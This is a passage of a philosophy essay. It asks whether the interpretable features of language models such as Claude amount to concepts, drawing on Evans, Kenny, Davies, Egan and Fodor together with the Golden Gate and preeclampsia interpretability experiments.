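Evans derived the constraint from his account of what a thinker knows, rather than stipulating it as part of what "thought" means. Let $\delta$ stand for any object, identified by whatever fundamentally distinguishes it from other objects. For a bridge, this would be its place at a given time. To have the concept of being closed is to know what it is for "$\delta$ is closed" to be true, whichever bridge $\delta$ may be. To have an Idea of the Golden Gate Bridge is to know what it is for "$\delta$ is the Golden Gate Bridge" to be true. Someone who knows both things knows what it is for the Golden Gate Bridge to be closed, since that is for some $\delta$ to be both the Golden Gate Bridge and closed. Her knowledge of what it is to be closed isn't tied to a particular bridge, so she can use it in thoughts about every bridge she can identify.

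Christopher Peacocke, in *A Study of Concepts* (1992), objected that this argument depends on a questionable theory of what makes objects distinct. He derived the constraint from a more abstract principle, that to possess a concept is to know what it is for something to be the concept's reference. A thinker who can judge that *a* is *F*, and who also has the concept *b*, knows what it is to be *b*, what it is to be *F*, and what it is to combine an object with a property in a judgement. That is all she needs to judge that *b* is *F*. The derivation works equally well for numbers and moments in time. Lievers replies that Peacocke gains this breadth by treating the connection between thought and perception as an afterthought.

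How much the constraint requires of a machine depends on which derivation we accept. On Evans's, a system that could write every sentence in the grid but did not grasp what makes one bridge distinct from another would not be thinking about bridges. Peacocke's does not require the system to conceive of the world in this way, but the system would still have to *know* what its concepts refer to, and the derivation doesn't explain how it could come to know this.

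### How strong the constraint should be

In a footnote, Evans limited the constraint to predicates of a suitable category, so someone who can think about Julius Caesar and about prime numbers need not be able to think that Caesar is a prime number. Elisabeth Camp rejected this limit in *The Generality Constraint and Categorial Restrictions* (2004). She argued that we understand absurd sentences like "Caesar is a prime number", since we can see what would follow from them.

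In *Putting Thoughts to Work* (2009), however, Camp set a lower standard for having concepts at all. A thinker has to be able to entertain *many* of the thoughts that result from recombining her representational abilities, which is a weaker condition than Evans's. Camp also added a condition to Evans's, that the thinker must be able to do this when the things she is thinking about are not in front of her. An animal that could represent a predator in many combinations, but only while looking at one, would not meet this second condition.

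Peter Carruthers went further in *Invertebrate Concepts Confront the Generality Constraint (and Win)* (2009). A honeybee can combine what is at a place with the place's direction and distance from the hive, but it cannot combine everything it represents with everything else. Carruthers saw no reason to deny it concepts on that account. He proposed that a creature able to think that *a* is *F* need only be able to think that *a* is *G* and that *b* is *F*, for *some* other *G* and *b*. This is weaker than Evans's constraint, which covers every *G* and *b* the thinker can conceive of.

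Others have also thought the full constraint too strong. *The Generality of Particular Thought* raises objections to two arguments for it and gives a new argument for a weaker version. Clapp and Duhau, in *Varieties of the generality constraint*, show that philosophers get into difficulties when they invoke the constraint without specifying which version they mean. These revisions make it easier to credit bees, and perhaps some machines, with concepts. They don't make it easier to credit a feature with them, because even three cells in an L are three thoughts, and it is the creature that can have all three.

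Whether current language models meet any version of the constraint is a separate question. They can write fluent sentences that apply almost any predicate to the Golden Gate Bridge. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) caution that such performance is only defeasible evidence of the underlying competence, since a model may rely on shallow regularities in its training data. They add that failures can also mislead, when something unrelated to the ability interferes.

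### Ability, exercise and vehicle

Evans said little about how an ability relates to the machinery behind it. Anthony Kenny wrote more about this, most fully in *The Metaphysics of Mind* (1989). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Kenny, Michael Dummett, and Bennett and Hacker among those who take concepts to be abilities of cognitive agents.

Kenny's example is the power of whisky to intoxicate. Whisky has this power and exercises it when somebody drinks it and gets drunk. The *vehicle* of the power is the alcohol, the ingredient that makes whisky intoxicating. A vehicle is a concrete thing that can be located and measured, but it makes no sense to ask how wide the power is or where in the bottle it lies. This doesn't make the power supernatural. Kenny pointed out that his key's ability to open his front door is not a concrete object either, and nobody thinks that ability is supernatural.

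On Kenny's scheme, Claude would have the concept of the bridge, if anything in this case does, and would exercise it in acts such as answering a question about the toll. The Golden Gate feature would be a vehicle, or more likely a small part of one. Its activation would not itself be an exercise of the concept, just as alcohol entering the bloodstream is part of how whisky makes someone drunk but is not itself the whisky making someone drunk. An ability also persists when it is not being exercised. During a conversation about tax law the feature's strength is presumably zero, but a Claude that had the concept before the conversation would have it throughout.

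A feature is much more like the shape of a key than the alcohol in whisky. Alcohol is intoxicating by itself, so a distiller who extracts it has something with the same power. A key's shape opens nothing without the metal, and what it enables the key to do depends partly on the lock, so the key no longer opens the door once someone changes the lock. Similarly, a feature's direction means nothing in another model whose later layers do not respond to it in the same way.

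Kenny thought that philosophers tend to confuse an ability with its exercise, as behaviourists do when they identify the mind with behaviour, or with its vehicle, as materialists do when they identify the mind with the brain. Calling the Golden Gate feature Claude's concept of the bridge would confuse an ability with its vehicle, but only if a concept is an ability, and Kenny's scheme gives Fodor no independent reason to accept that it is.

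### Belief and tacit knowledge

A different argument, from Evans (1981), connects concepts with what a thinker can *do* with a piece of information. *Semantic theory and tacit knowledge* is a reply to Crispin Wright about whether ordinary speakers know the rules in a theory of their language. Most speakers cannot state the rules, but they understand new sentences just as the rules predict, so some philosophers and linguists credit them with *tacit* knowledge. Evans agreed that this phrase describes something real in speakers, but he denied that it is belief.

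Wright (1986) reports an example from Evans. A rat that has been ill after eating a certain food will avoid that food, and we might casually say that the rat believes the food is poisonous. A person who believes that food is poisonous may also avoid it, but she may instead lock it away from her children, put it out to kill rats, serve it to an enemy or, if she is in despair, eat it herself. What she does depends on what else she believes and wants. Her belief could serve any number of projects, whereas the rat's state serves only one, avoiding illness. Tacit knowledge of grammar is similarly limited. It serves speaking and understanding, but the speaker cannot use it to plan a holiday. Stephen Stich had already called isolated states of this kind subdoxastic, meaning below the level of belief.

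A thinker puts a belief to many uses by drawing inferences from it, and those inferences depend on what the belief has in common with other beliefs. The person who thinks that this food is poisonous can conclude that it will harm her dog because she knows in general what follows from something's being poisonous. She would apply the same knowledge to a mushroom. So a creature with beliefs must have concepts that recur across them, which is the Generality Constraint again.

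The example is probably unfair to rats. In the year Evans's paper appeared, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson reported an experiment in which they trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets, then made them ill after they ate the pellets. When these rats next had access to the lever, with no pellets available, they pressed it less than rats that still liked the sugar. The rats that had been made ill seem to have combined what they had learned about the pellets with what they had learned about the lever, so learning about the pellets did more than make them avoid the food. Evans's distinction survives, but it looks like a matter of degree, and a rat's state may be partway along the scale.

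It is hard to place the Golden Gate feature on that scale. "The Golden Gate Bridge" is neither true nor false, so a state that represents only the bridge cannot be a belief about it, though it could contribute to beliefs. A belief serves a project when it is relevant to it. Someone who believed that the bridge was closed would tell a friend who was about to drive across it, but wouldn't mention it when the friend asked for a love story. Clamping the feature made Golden Gate Claude bring up the bridge in all sorts of answers, including ones where it was irrelevant, so the range of those answers doesn't show that the feature serves many projects in the way a belief does. Evidence for that would have to come from the model running normally, with other states determining whether and how the bridge comes up.

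### When the person has the information

In chapter 6 of *The Varieties of Reference*, around page 158, Evans asked what has to happen for a person to have a piece of information that is already in some part of her brain. As Bermúdez and Macpherson explain in *Nonconceptual Content and the Nature of Perceptual Experience*, Evans had been discussing how we hear the direction of a sound. A state of the auditory system gets its spatial content for an organism by being linked to useful behaviour, such as turning or moving towards the source. Evans thought that evolution could have produced creatures with such links long before there were any conscious subjects. In these creatures, information about where a sound came from would guide behaviour without any subject being aware of it.

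Evans thought the same input must also feed what he called "a thinking, concept-applying and reasoning system", so that the subject's thoughts and plans come to depend on it. Then the person has the information, not just part of her brain. His example was blindsight, a condition in which damage to the visual cortex leaves people reporting that they see nothing in part of their visual field. When an experimenter makes them choose, they can identify what is there well above chance, though they believe they are guessing. They tend not to act on the information unprompted. A man with blindsight would not reach for a glass of water in the blind part of his field, even if he was very thirsty. In *Toward a Cognitive Theory of Consciousness* (1978), Dennett had likewise written that the subject of conscious access is the person, not any of the person's parts.

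Evans therefore attributes more to parts than Bennett and Hacker do. He allows that a part of the brain can carry information, and sets further conditions only for attributing that information to the person. By this standard, the Golden Gate feature, to which later layers respond, is so far comparable only to the auditory system of a creature that turns towards sounds.

Bermúdez and Macpherson object that Evans got the explanation of blindsight backwards. Perhaps the patients' visual discriminations fail to inform their plans *because* those discriminations are not conscious experiences. And even if visual information is never conscious in people who reason unless it reaches their reasoning, animals without concepts might still have experiences. This is a good objection to Evans's account of consciousness, but it doesn't affect his claim about when a *thinker* has information. That claim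 has a different limitation, because it assumes a system that applies concepts. If we already know that there is a thinker, we can use the claim to tell whether a particular piece of information has reached it. We can't use it to find out whether Claude is a thinker, because applying it to Claude assumes that Claude is one.

### Whether Evans excludes inner states

Evans said that thoughts are not composed of inner elements, but he did not deny that what goes on inside a thinker bears on her concepts. In the same section he held that if a person's understanding of sentences is structured, there must be a common explanation of her understanding of "*a* is *F*" and "*a* is *G*", centred on a *state*, her understanding of the name "*a*". He extended this to thoughts, so when someone thinks that the bridge is orange and later that it is closed, part of the explanation is the same both times.

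How much this commits Evans to depends on what kind of state he meant. He might have meant a state of the whole person, namely her ability to think about the bridge. The explanation would then risk being empty, like that of Molière's doctor, who said that opium puts people to sleep because it has a dormitive power. Saying that someone can think many things about the bridge because she has the ability to think about it explains something only if the ability is more than a label for the pattern it is meant to explain.

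In *Are There Different Kinds of Content?*, Heck imagines labelling each of a person's beliefs with a number instead of a sentence. We could still state the Generality Constraint as a complicated relation among the numbers, but it would be one arbitrary-looking generalisation among countless others. If we instead describe a belief as having the structure "*a* is *F*", the constraint is just what we should expect. Heck takes this to show that the structure has to help explain the pattern. The pattern alone, which Heck calls a weak form of the constraint, does not establish that thoughts are structured. A machine with a separate stored entry for every cell in the grid would display the same pattern, but having the four thoughts would involve four unrelated states, and the machine would not exercise any ability twice.

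Heck adds that a thinker's capacities to think of *a* and to think of things as *F* also need explaining, and a state inside the thinker could help explain them. Evans was already willing to appeal to such a state in his 1981 paper, which uses an invented language of a hundred sentences to argue that tacit knowledge requires a real cause common to many performances. Martin Davies later developed this idea. The paper is about knowledge of a language's rules, not concepts, so applying its requirement to concepts takes some interpretation. But if Evans did not require a real common cause for concepts too, the common explanation he asked for would be hard to tell apart from that of Molière's doctor, who says opium causes sleep because it has the power to cause sleep.

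On the more natural reading, Evans requires that something inside the thinker help explain all the thoughts that involve a given concept, but he is neutral about what it looks like. It need not be a symbol or a direction in a single layer, and it could be spread over much of the network. The Golden Gate feature could therefore be part of what explains why Claude can produce so many different thoughts about the bridge, if they are thoughts. Evans's argument does rule out inferring the concept from the feature without considering the rest of the system. It doesn't refute Fodor, who took the same pattern as evidence *for* inner symbols. Fodor's reason was that a system that builds its thoughts out of reusable symbols can recombine them. He could agree that a state counts as a symbol for the bridge only because of how the whole system uses it, and still hold that the symbol is that particular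 state, just as a coin in someone's pocket is money only because of what people do with it.

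## The reply that features realize the system's concepts

Someone can accept most of what Evans, Bennett and Hacker say and still think that features bear on whether a model has concepts. On this view, if anything has the concept of the Golden Gate Bridge, it is Claude. But something inside Claude has to explain why it has the concept rather than lacking it, and the Golden Gate Bridge feature may be an important part of that. Philosophers would say the feature *realizes* Claude's possession of the concept.

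### Realization by causal role

Functionalists define a mental state by its causal role, meaning what typically causes it and what it typically causes. Wanting an ice cream is, very roughly, the state that makes a person walk round the corner if she believes an ice cream kiosk is there. The definition doesn't mention neurons, so whatever state plays that role in a creature realizes the creature's desire.

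A heating system is a simpler case. It calls for heat when it is in a state that a cold room causes and that makes the boiler fire. In an old thermostat this state is the bend in a metal strip, and in a newer one it is a voltage in a chip. In general, a system $x$ is in a role state $S$ just when it has some internal state $P$ that plays the role:

$$S(x) \iff \exists P\,[\,P(x) \wedge R(P,x)\,]$$

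Here $P(x)$ means that $x$ has the internal state $P$, and $R(P,x)$ means that in $x$ this state has the causes and effects that define $S$.

Sydney Shoemaker pointed out in *Some Varieties of Functionalism* (1981) that "the realizer" is ambiguous. The *core realizer* is $P$ alone, the bend in the strip. The *total realizer* is everything inside the brackets, that is, the bend, the wiring, the boiler and the connections through which the bend controls the boiler. Only the total realizer guarantees that the system calls for heat. A strip unscrewed and left on a windowsill will still bend on cold nights, but nothing will be calling for heat.

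The Golden Gate feature could be at most a core realizer. If an engineer changed only the later layers of Claude 3 Sonnet, so that they ignored the feature's direction, the feature would still be active on the same sentences and photographs, but it would make no difference to anything Claude wrote. So the total realizer has to include the earlier layers, which make the feature respond to the bridge, and the later layers, which use the feature. Researchers therefore can't find out whether a feature is a core realizer by examining it alone. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* likewise says of mechanisms in general that to learn what a part does, researchers have to find out what it contributes to the system's behaviour.

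The feature deserves special mention even if the total realizer is the whole network. Most of the network belongs to the total realizer of almost every concept Claude has. The later layers that use the bridge direction, for example, also use the directions for tunnels and tax law. The core realizer, which is the feature, differs from one concept to the next, so it is the natural thing to cite in explaining why Claude has the concept of a bridge as well as the others.

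The formula above describes a state that a system can enter and leave, but a thinker keeps a concept while she is asleep or thinking about something else. Beckmann and Queloz distinguish a feature's activations from the weights that dispose the model to produce them. The weights are the strengths of the connections between the model's units, and the model has them permanently. So activity along the bridge direction would be the core realizer of Claude's thinking of the bridge on a particular occasion, and the weights that produce and use this activity would realize its having the concept. In the thermostat, the strip's bend on a cold night corresponds to the activity, and its being made of two metals that expand at different rates corresponds to the weights.

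Bennett and Hacker could accept all this, since they already call the brain the vehicle of a person's abilities. The realizer reply conflicts with their view only if it adds that facts about a system's internals can help determine *whether* it has a concept, not just how it has one. One of Evans's own examples supports this addition.

### A hundred sentences

The example comes from Evans's 1981 paper on tacit knowledge. He imagined a language with ten names, including one for John and one for Harry, and ten predicates, including ones meaning *is bald* and *is happy*. Every name combines with every predicate, which gives a hundred sentences. W. V. Quine had argued that if two sets of rules fit a speaker's behaviour equally well, there is no fact about which set she is following. Evans used his imagined language to show what such a fact could be.

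Two speakers could understand all hundred sentences and never disagree about what one means. One, the phrasebook speaker, has a separate disposition for each sentence, so her understanding of "John is bald" is independent of her understanding of "John is happy". The other, the compositional speaker, has twenty states, one for each word, and uses two of them whenever she hears a sentence. The difference between the speakers shows up when something changes inside them.

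| | Phrasebook speaker | Compositional speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Internal states | 100 | 20 |
| Sentences understood | 100 | 100 |
| Sentences left after losing one state | 99 | 90 |
| Sentences left after losing two states | 98 | 80, or 81 if one was for a name and the other for a predicate |
| New states needed to use an eleventh name | 10 | 1 |

If a small stroke destroyed one of the phrasebook speaker's states, she would lose only one sentence, such as "John is bald." If the compositional speaker lost her state for John's name, she would lose all ten sentences about John and keep the other ninety. Evans thought that patterns of loss like these, and patterns of learning, are evidence about a speaker's real states, even when her present use of the language fits either arrangement.

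Ablating a feature is comparable to the stroke. Researchers set the feature's strength to zero while the network runs and see what the model can no longer do. If the Golden Gate feature works like one of the compositional speaker's states, ablating it should damage Claude's answers about the bridge's colour, length, history and tolls, but not its answers about the Bay Bridge. If Claude were more like the phrasebook speaker, ablating any one state would damage only one of these answers.

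Real results are harder to interpret than Evans's hypothetical ones. Claude's output is a set of probabilities, so its competence can decline without disappearing. An ablation that changes nothing could mean that the feature was idle or that a parallel mechanism took over, as often happens in networks with the organisation Queloz and Beckmann call polyphony. Even losing ten sentences at once doesn't prove that the speaker was compositional. If the phrasebook speaker could no longer hear John's name, she would also lose ten sentences, because all ten dispositions depended on hearing it, even though she never had a reusable understanding of the name.

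A network could fail in the same way if researchers ablated something that merely helps it read the words "Golden Gate Bridge". The Golden Gate feature is less open to this worry than most, because it is also active on pictures of the bridge and on descriptions that don't name it. More generally, a shared state has to do the right job in all ten cases. Martin Davies built this requirement into his account of what it takes to be a thinker.

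### Davies's argument

Davies set out the argument in *Concepts, Connectionism, and the Language of Thought* (1991). Connectionism was the programme of modelling the mind with artificial neural networks, which were then tiny by present standards. The steps that matter here are these:

1. A thinker has concepts, so her thoughts meet Evans's Generality Constraint and her inferences follow similar patterns. If she can see that the Golden Gate Bridge is closed and so no cars can cross it, she can draw the same conclusion about the Bay Bridge when it is closed.
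2. These inferences are exercises of one concept only if they have a common explanation in one state or mechanism inside her. Davies calls this *causal systematicity*.
3. So a system that lacks causal systematicity has no concepts and is not a thinker, however sensible its behaviour.

Davies's definition of causal systematicity deals with the deaf phrasebook speaker. A system is causally systematic relative to a pattern relating its inputs to its outputs if one mechanism explains every transition that fits the pattern. One such pattern is inferring from any bridge's being closed that no cars can cross it. Davies writes that causal systematicity "requires real commonality of process." The mechanism must take the system from input to output in accordance with the pattern, and not merely occur in each case, as hearing the name does for the phrasebook speaker.

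*Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* (Egan 1995) restates the second step as a "uniform realization constraint", under which a thinker has a concept only if some type of computational state realizes it in her and her mind uses that type of state in every process that involves the concept. The compositional speaker meets this constraint for all twenty of her words, while the phrasebook speaker meets it for none.

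Davies thought that many connectionist networks would fail the test too. Paul Smolensky, a leading connectionist, had written in 1988 that a network's patterns of activity for coffee in a cup, coffee in a jar and coffee with sugar bear only a family resemblance to one another. Strictly speaking, no single state in such a network is its representation of coffee. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn had already concluded on similar grounds that these networks were poor models of human thought. Davies drew the more alarming conclusion that if human brains turned out to be networks of this kind, we would not be thinkers either.

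If the argument works, it establishes the claim the realizer reply depends on, that two systems could produce the same sentences and yet, because of their internal states, only one of them thinks.

### Objections to the second step

Egan accepts that the inferences a thinker makes about closed bridges come from a common capacity, her mastery of the concept. She denies that we can learn from ordinary thinking about the mind how anyone's brain realizes this capacity. Children are competent at attributing beliefs and desires by the age of six or seven, and there is no evidence that they have any view about internal architecture. They attribute an inner state that has a content and affects behaviour. In Egan's view, Davies's requirement of a single reusable state comes from the classical computational picture of the mind, which had been dominant for twenty years, so it is no surprise that networks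 fail to meet it.

A single state may not look like one at a lower level of description. Molecular geneticists treat the gene responsible for sickle-cell anaemia as a single thing with a distinctive effect, but a biochemist may see the chemical structure that realizes it as an arbitrary collection. Egan uses this example to answer a related argument by William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon, but it also counts against a strict reading of Davies. Smolensky's network might have one state of representing coffee that takes slightly different forms in a cup and in a jar. An overly strict reading would put that network in the same class as a look-up table, which seems wrong, because the patterns for coffee have something in common and the entries in a table need not.

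Andy Clark's reply is more radical. He holds that a creature must show systematicity to be described as having thoughts at all, and that systematicity therefore needs no matching structure inside the creature.

This is also an odd way to reach a conclusion about brains. Davies (2004), in *Aunty's Argument and Armchair Knowledge*, describes his argument as "relatively non-empirical in character". I know without doing any science that I am a thinker. If philosophy alone could show that thinkers must have causally systematic brains, I could learn something about how my brain is organised without examining it. Davies replies, roughly, that my reasons for the premises don't carry over to the conclusion. Many readers will prefer to conclude that the second step is too strong.

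This last objection is much weaker when applied to Claude. We are so sure that human beings are thinkers that we resist the conclusion that they might not be. Nobody has comparable grounds for certainty that Claude is a thinker, so discovering that it lacked causal systematicity could reasonably count against that claim.

Davies says that anyone who rejects his conclusion must accept behaviourism, according to which nothing inside a system could show that it isn't a thinker. Egan shows that this is a false choice. She imagines a robot that behaves exactly like a person because Martians are moving its limbs and mouth by remote control. The robot has no beliefs of its own, since its behaviour doesn't come from inner states with the right causal roles. So Egan also thinks that what goes on inside matters, though she requires much less of it than Davies does.

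The defensible part of the second step probably lies between them. The phrasebook speaker would meet Egan's condition, because nobody else is moving her mouth. But her hundred dispositions seem a poor basis for saying that she has the concept of baldness, when nothing in her connects John's being bald with Harry's. If the common cause can be messy, so that a family of similar patterns counts, the step excludes her but not Smolensky's network. Allowing this also makes causal systematicity a matter of degree.

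Features look better suited to Davies's requirement than the networks of the 1980s did, because a feature is the same direction whether the text is about the bridge's colour or its tolls. This constancy is partly an artefact of the method. A sparse autoencoder approximates every activation using a fixed list of directions, so those directions would stay the same even if the network's own representation of the bridge shifted a little from context to context. Finding one direction that covers so many references to the bridge is still informative, but the representation could still vary in the part the autoencoder fails to reconstruct.

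The difference also matters in practice. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* gives the example of a doctor who consults a model about an unusual case. The model scores 95% on a benchmark of diagnoses, but a model relying on shortcuts could get the same score. The doctor needs to know how it will do on *this* patient, and she can't tell from past results which earlier cases were relevantly similar. Only something in the model that persists from case to case could justify her trust. Whether the model has a hundred dispositions or twenty reusable states therefore affects what she should expect from it next.

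### What makes a state play the role

Beckmann and Queloz give the most developed account of features as the basis of understanding. Their lowest tier, *conceptual understanding*, requires a model to connect different manifestations of a thing under one internal representation. They cite an "eye" feature that is active on descriptions of eyes in several languages, on the colon in a typed smiling face, and on lines of code that draw an eye. In the next tier, *state-of-the-world understanding*, a model connects features to represent facts, such as that Michael Jordan is a basketball player. *Principled understanding* comes from finding a rule that covers many facts.

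They also explain why training would produce such features. A language model learns by predicting the next token, and it will learn to distinguish the Golden Gate Bridge from the Brooklyn Bridge only if the distinction improves its predictions. Training therefore keeps the features that help with output, which supports the claim that they play a causal role. However, people may not have a word for every distinction that is useful to the model.

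Conceptual understanding in this sense requires much less than Evans's concept possession. The filter that sorts photographs and captions into "Golden Gate" and "other" can't think anything about the bridge. But it seems to qualify for the lowest tier if it has one internal state for all the photographs and captions of the bridge, and that state determines which folder they go into. In Evans's grid, the lowest tier supplies a label for a row and the next tier starts to fill in the cells. A follower of Evans would say there is no concept until both are in place. So the account describes a plausible core realizer, and leaves much of the total realizer to the higher tiers.

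*Representation in large language models* (Yetman 2025) gives four conditions that are together enough for a system to have a representation. It isn't obvious that the evidence from steering shows that all four are met.

| Yetman's condition | What it requires | The Golden Gate feature |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The state carries information about the thing represented | Active on text and pictures of the bridge |
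| Exploitability | The system can adjust its behaviour to the state in a way that suits its content | Clamping makes Claude bring up the bridge |
| Behaviour | Using this information enables robust behaviour related to the thing | Plausible, but amplifying the feature doesn't test it |
| Role | The state is part of the mechanism that produces this behaviour | Needs evidence from Claude running normally |

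Information comes very cheaply. Yetman measures it as mutual information,

$$I(R,z) = H(R) - H(R \mid z)$$

where $H(R)$ is the uncertainty about the internal state $R$ and $H(R \mid z)$ is the uncertainty that remains once the feature of the world $z$ is known. Any value above zero is enough. The measure is also symmetrical, so the bridge carries as much information about Claude's activations as they carry about the bridge, and nobody thinks the bridge represents Claude. The other conditions do most of the work. Yetman's example is a map of Toronto. Someone who uses it to find her way is exploiting the information it carries about streets. If she uses it to soak up spilled milk, she isn't. The map also carries information about the ink available at the printer's, but it doesn't represent the ink, because that information plays no part in her navigation.

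To satisfy the last two conditions, researchers need to interfere with a feature when the model is already relying on it, which the clamping experiment did not do.

Beckmann and Queloz credit both Yetman and Iwan Williams with the idea that a representation must explain successful performance. Yetman's condition is weaker, because it requires only that the representation explain robust behaviour, whether or not that behaviour succeeds. Someone who holds her map upside down will get lost in a regular way, and Yetman sees no reason to say that she no longer has a map.

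Williams's *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) considers a different source of content, the structural correspondence between a model's internal states and the world. Researchers have found directions in a language model that correspond to the latitude and longitude of places, so the relations among its internal states resemble the relations among cities on a globe. Williams argues that this resemblance is not enough by itself for the model to represent the real world and not just text. A coffee stain that happens to be shaped like Iceland does not represent Iceland. But the correspondence can ground content about the world if it plays an appropriate role in how the model performs its tasks, and Williams considers this a live empirical possibility for models trained only on text.

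In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière make the argument from selection that Beckmann and Queloz rely on. Training keeps and strengthens the internal states that improve the model's predictions, so it can give those states functions, much as natural selection gave the heart the function of pumping blood.

If training gave the Golden Gate direction the function of representing the bridge, then its activity in a model that is describing its own physical form is an error, even though researchers caused it. The weak activity on other San Francisco landmarks is harder to classify. It may be a frequent small error, or the direction's function may always have been broader than its label. To decide, we would need to know which effects training selected. These criteria establish only whether a state is fit to be a core realizer. Neither Williams nor Mollo and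 Millière thereby show that Claude has concepts, and Yetman explicitly stays neutral on whether the representations amount to concepts.

### A diagnosis inside Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues report an experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, that comes closer to the evidence Yetman's last two conditions require. They gave the model a case of the kind medical students practise on. A 32-year-old woman who is 30 weeks pregnant has severe pain in the upper right of her abdomen, a mild headache and nausea. Her blood pressure is 162/98, and her liver enzymes are slightly raised. The researchers asked the model which other symptom her doctors should ask about if they could ask about only one.

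The model's most likely answer was visual disturbances, and another likely one was protein in the urine. Both are signs of preeclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy disorder involving high blood pressure. Neither the question nor these answers contained the word "preeclampsia", so if the model used the diagnosis, it did so internally.

To find out, Lindsey and colleagues built a substitute for the network in which features replace many of the original components. They used it to trace which features influenced which others on this question. Features for pregnancy, high blood pressure, headache, abdominal pain and abnormal liver tests helped activate a group of features related to preeclampsia. That group raised the probability of the two answers. Features for disorders of the gallbladder and bile ducts were also active, which makes medical sense because these disorders can also cause this kind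 of pain.

The researchers then suppressed the preeclampsia features in the original model. Its leading answer changed from visual disturbances to decreased appetite, which fits a gallbladder or bile duct problem.

This experiment is better evidence of a causal role than Golden Gate Claude, because the researchers suppressed features the model was using rather than amplifying one it wasn't. With those features suppressed, the model gave a reasonable answer for the next most plausible diagnosis. If they had only helped it write fluently, its sentence should have become worse instead. The findings about the patient hadn't changed, so the features seem to have linked those findings to the model's choice of question, as a diagnosis does in a doctor's reasoning. For a realizer theorist, they are good candidates for the core realizer of the model's thinking of preeclampsia in this case.

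The experiment's tracing relies on a substitute network that reproduces the original imperfectly, and Lindsey and colleagues say that it gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They also grouped the preeclampsia features by hand. "The state that the model uses for preeclampsia" is therefore several features with related labels, and its unity comes partly from the researchers' grouping.

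A follower of Evans would ask for something different, because the result concerns one question about one patient, which is one cell of the grid. A phrasebook speaker with a detailed entry for "pregnant woman, high blood pressure, abdominal pain" might also pass through an intermediate state labelled *preeclampsia* on the way to *visual disturbances*, yet have separate entries for how doctors treat the condition and who is most at risk of it. To distinguish this speaker from a compositional one, researchers would suppress the same features while asking about treatment, risk factors and the dangers to the baby, and check that answers about diabetes in pregnancy do not get worse. If the answers about preeclampsia got worse together, the model would resemble the compositional speaker. Davies would add that the features must make the right contribution in each case, so that suppressing them makes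 the model reason as if the patient had another condition, as it did when asked about symptoms.

Evans's example of the rat and the poisoned food suggests a second test. If the same features mattered both when the model chose a symptom and when it wrote a letter to the patient's employer, they would serve more than one project. Such results would show that the model's many performances with preeclampsia have a common cause inside it, which on Davies's view is part of what it takes for the model to have the concept. They would not show that the features themselves are thinkers.

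## The view that some features are themselves concepts

According to the realizer reply, a concept is an ability, and the task is to find the internal states behind it. Jerry Fodor rejected the idea that a concept is an ability. He thought a concept is itself one of those internal states, and that the ability comes from having it.

### Having a concept and being one

Fodor (1998), in *Concepts*, starts from the truism that explaining what a concept is also explains what it is to have one. Philosophers who take concepts to be abilities start instead with what it is to have a concept, and define the concept from that. Fodor took a concept to be a mental particular, a concrete item in someone's mind that can be a cause or an effect. Thoughts contain these items as parts, much as sentences contain words, so the same concept of a bridge occurs in the thought that the bridge is closed and in the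 thought that it is orange.

Fodor agreed that someone with the concept of a bridge can think about bridges, but he didn't conclude that the concept is an ability. A concept can give someone an ability without being one, just as a library card is a piece of plastic that lets its owner borrow books.

If Fodor is right, anyone who uses the argument from levels to deny that features are concepts has confused a concept with having one. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science calls the relation between the two levels on this view "mirroring". For example, when a person reasons that the bridge is closed and so no cars can cross it, one inner symbol causes another in a matching order.

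Fodor also held the unusual view that a concept's content depends entirely on lawlike causal relations between the symbol and things in the world, and not at all on the conclusions a thinker draws. So a person could have the concept BACHELOR (Fodor writes concepts in capitals) without having UNMARRIED, even though bachelors are necessarily unmarried. This view, called atomism, seems to suit features, since researchers name a feature after whatever activates it.

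But content is only part of a concept for Fodor. WATER and H2O have the same content, yet someone can believe there is water in her glass without believing there is H2O in it. Fodor explained this by supposing that she has two representations with different effects on her thinking. A feature that was equally active for "water" and "H2O" would have the right content for both concepts, but could not by itself be either of them.

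### Margolis and Laurence's defence

Margolis and Laurence (2007), in *The Ontology of Concepts*, defend the view that concepts are mental representations. One of their main arguments is based on the number of thoughts people can have. If there are ten words to choose from at each place in a twenty-word sentence, there are $10^{20}$ possible sentences. People can understand such sentences the first time they meet them, and there are too many for the thoughts to have been stored in advance. A finite stock of representations, with rules for combining them, would explain how people do this. Saying only that people have an ability to combine their concepts restates the fact that needs explaining.

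The argument works well against someone who appeals only to abilities, but less well against the realizer reply, which also appeals to reusable states inside the thinker.

Margolis and Laurence also answer Simon Blackburn's objection that mental representations only postpone the problem of explaining meaning. If words get their meaning from representations, something must give the representations theirs. They reply that a representation could get its content in a way that a word could not. For example, seeing a bird rarely makes people say "that's a bird", but it may well make them *think* it. They add that we have other reasons to believe in mental representations, such as the argument about twenty-word sentences, so nobody invented them just to put off explaining language.

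If psychologists found that the thought that birds fly and the thought that birds eat have no common part, Margolis and Laurence would be inclined to conclude that there are no concepts. They also refuse to extend their theory to every possible mind. They think a theory that covered Martians and angels would teach us little about concepts, just as a theory broad enough to include Martian "cells" without DNA would teach a biologist little about cells. So their arguments support the claim that *human* concepts are representations. Someone who wants to extend this claim to Claude has to show that the same kind of explanation works for Claude.

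### Fodor's five requirements

Fodor listed five requirements that any theory of concepts must meet, and called them "fallible but not negotiable".

| Requirement | What it means | Could a direction meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts are mental particulars | They are the kind of thing that can be a mental cause or effect | Yes, if we count each occasion of activity along the direction |
| Concepts are categories | They apply to things, correctly or incorrectly | Probably, if activity on the wrong thing is an error |
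| Concepts are compositional | They are parts of thoughts, which get their content from their parts | Partly; this is the hardest |
| Many concepts are learned | People are not born with all of them | Yes, since training produces the network's features |
| Concepts are public | Different thinkers can have the same one | Only if we sort directions by content |

To apply the first requirement, we need to distinguish types from tokens. The word "the" is a type, and each appearance of it on this page is a token. A direction is a type, since nothing happens merely because it exists. Its tokens are the occasions when the network's activity lies along it, and these have causes and effects.

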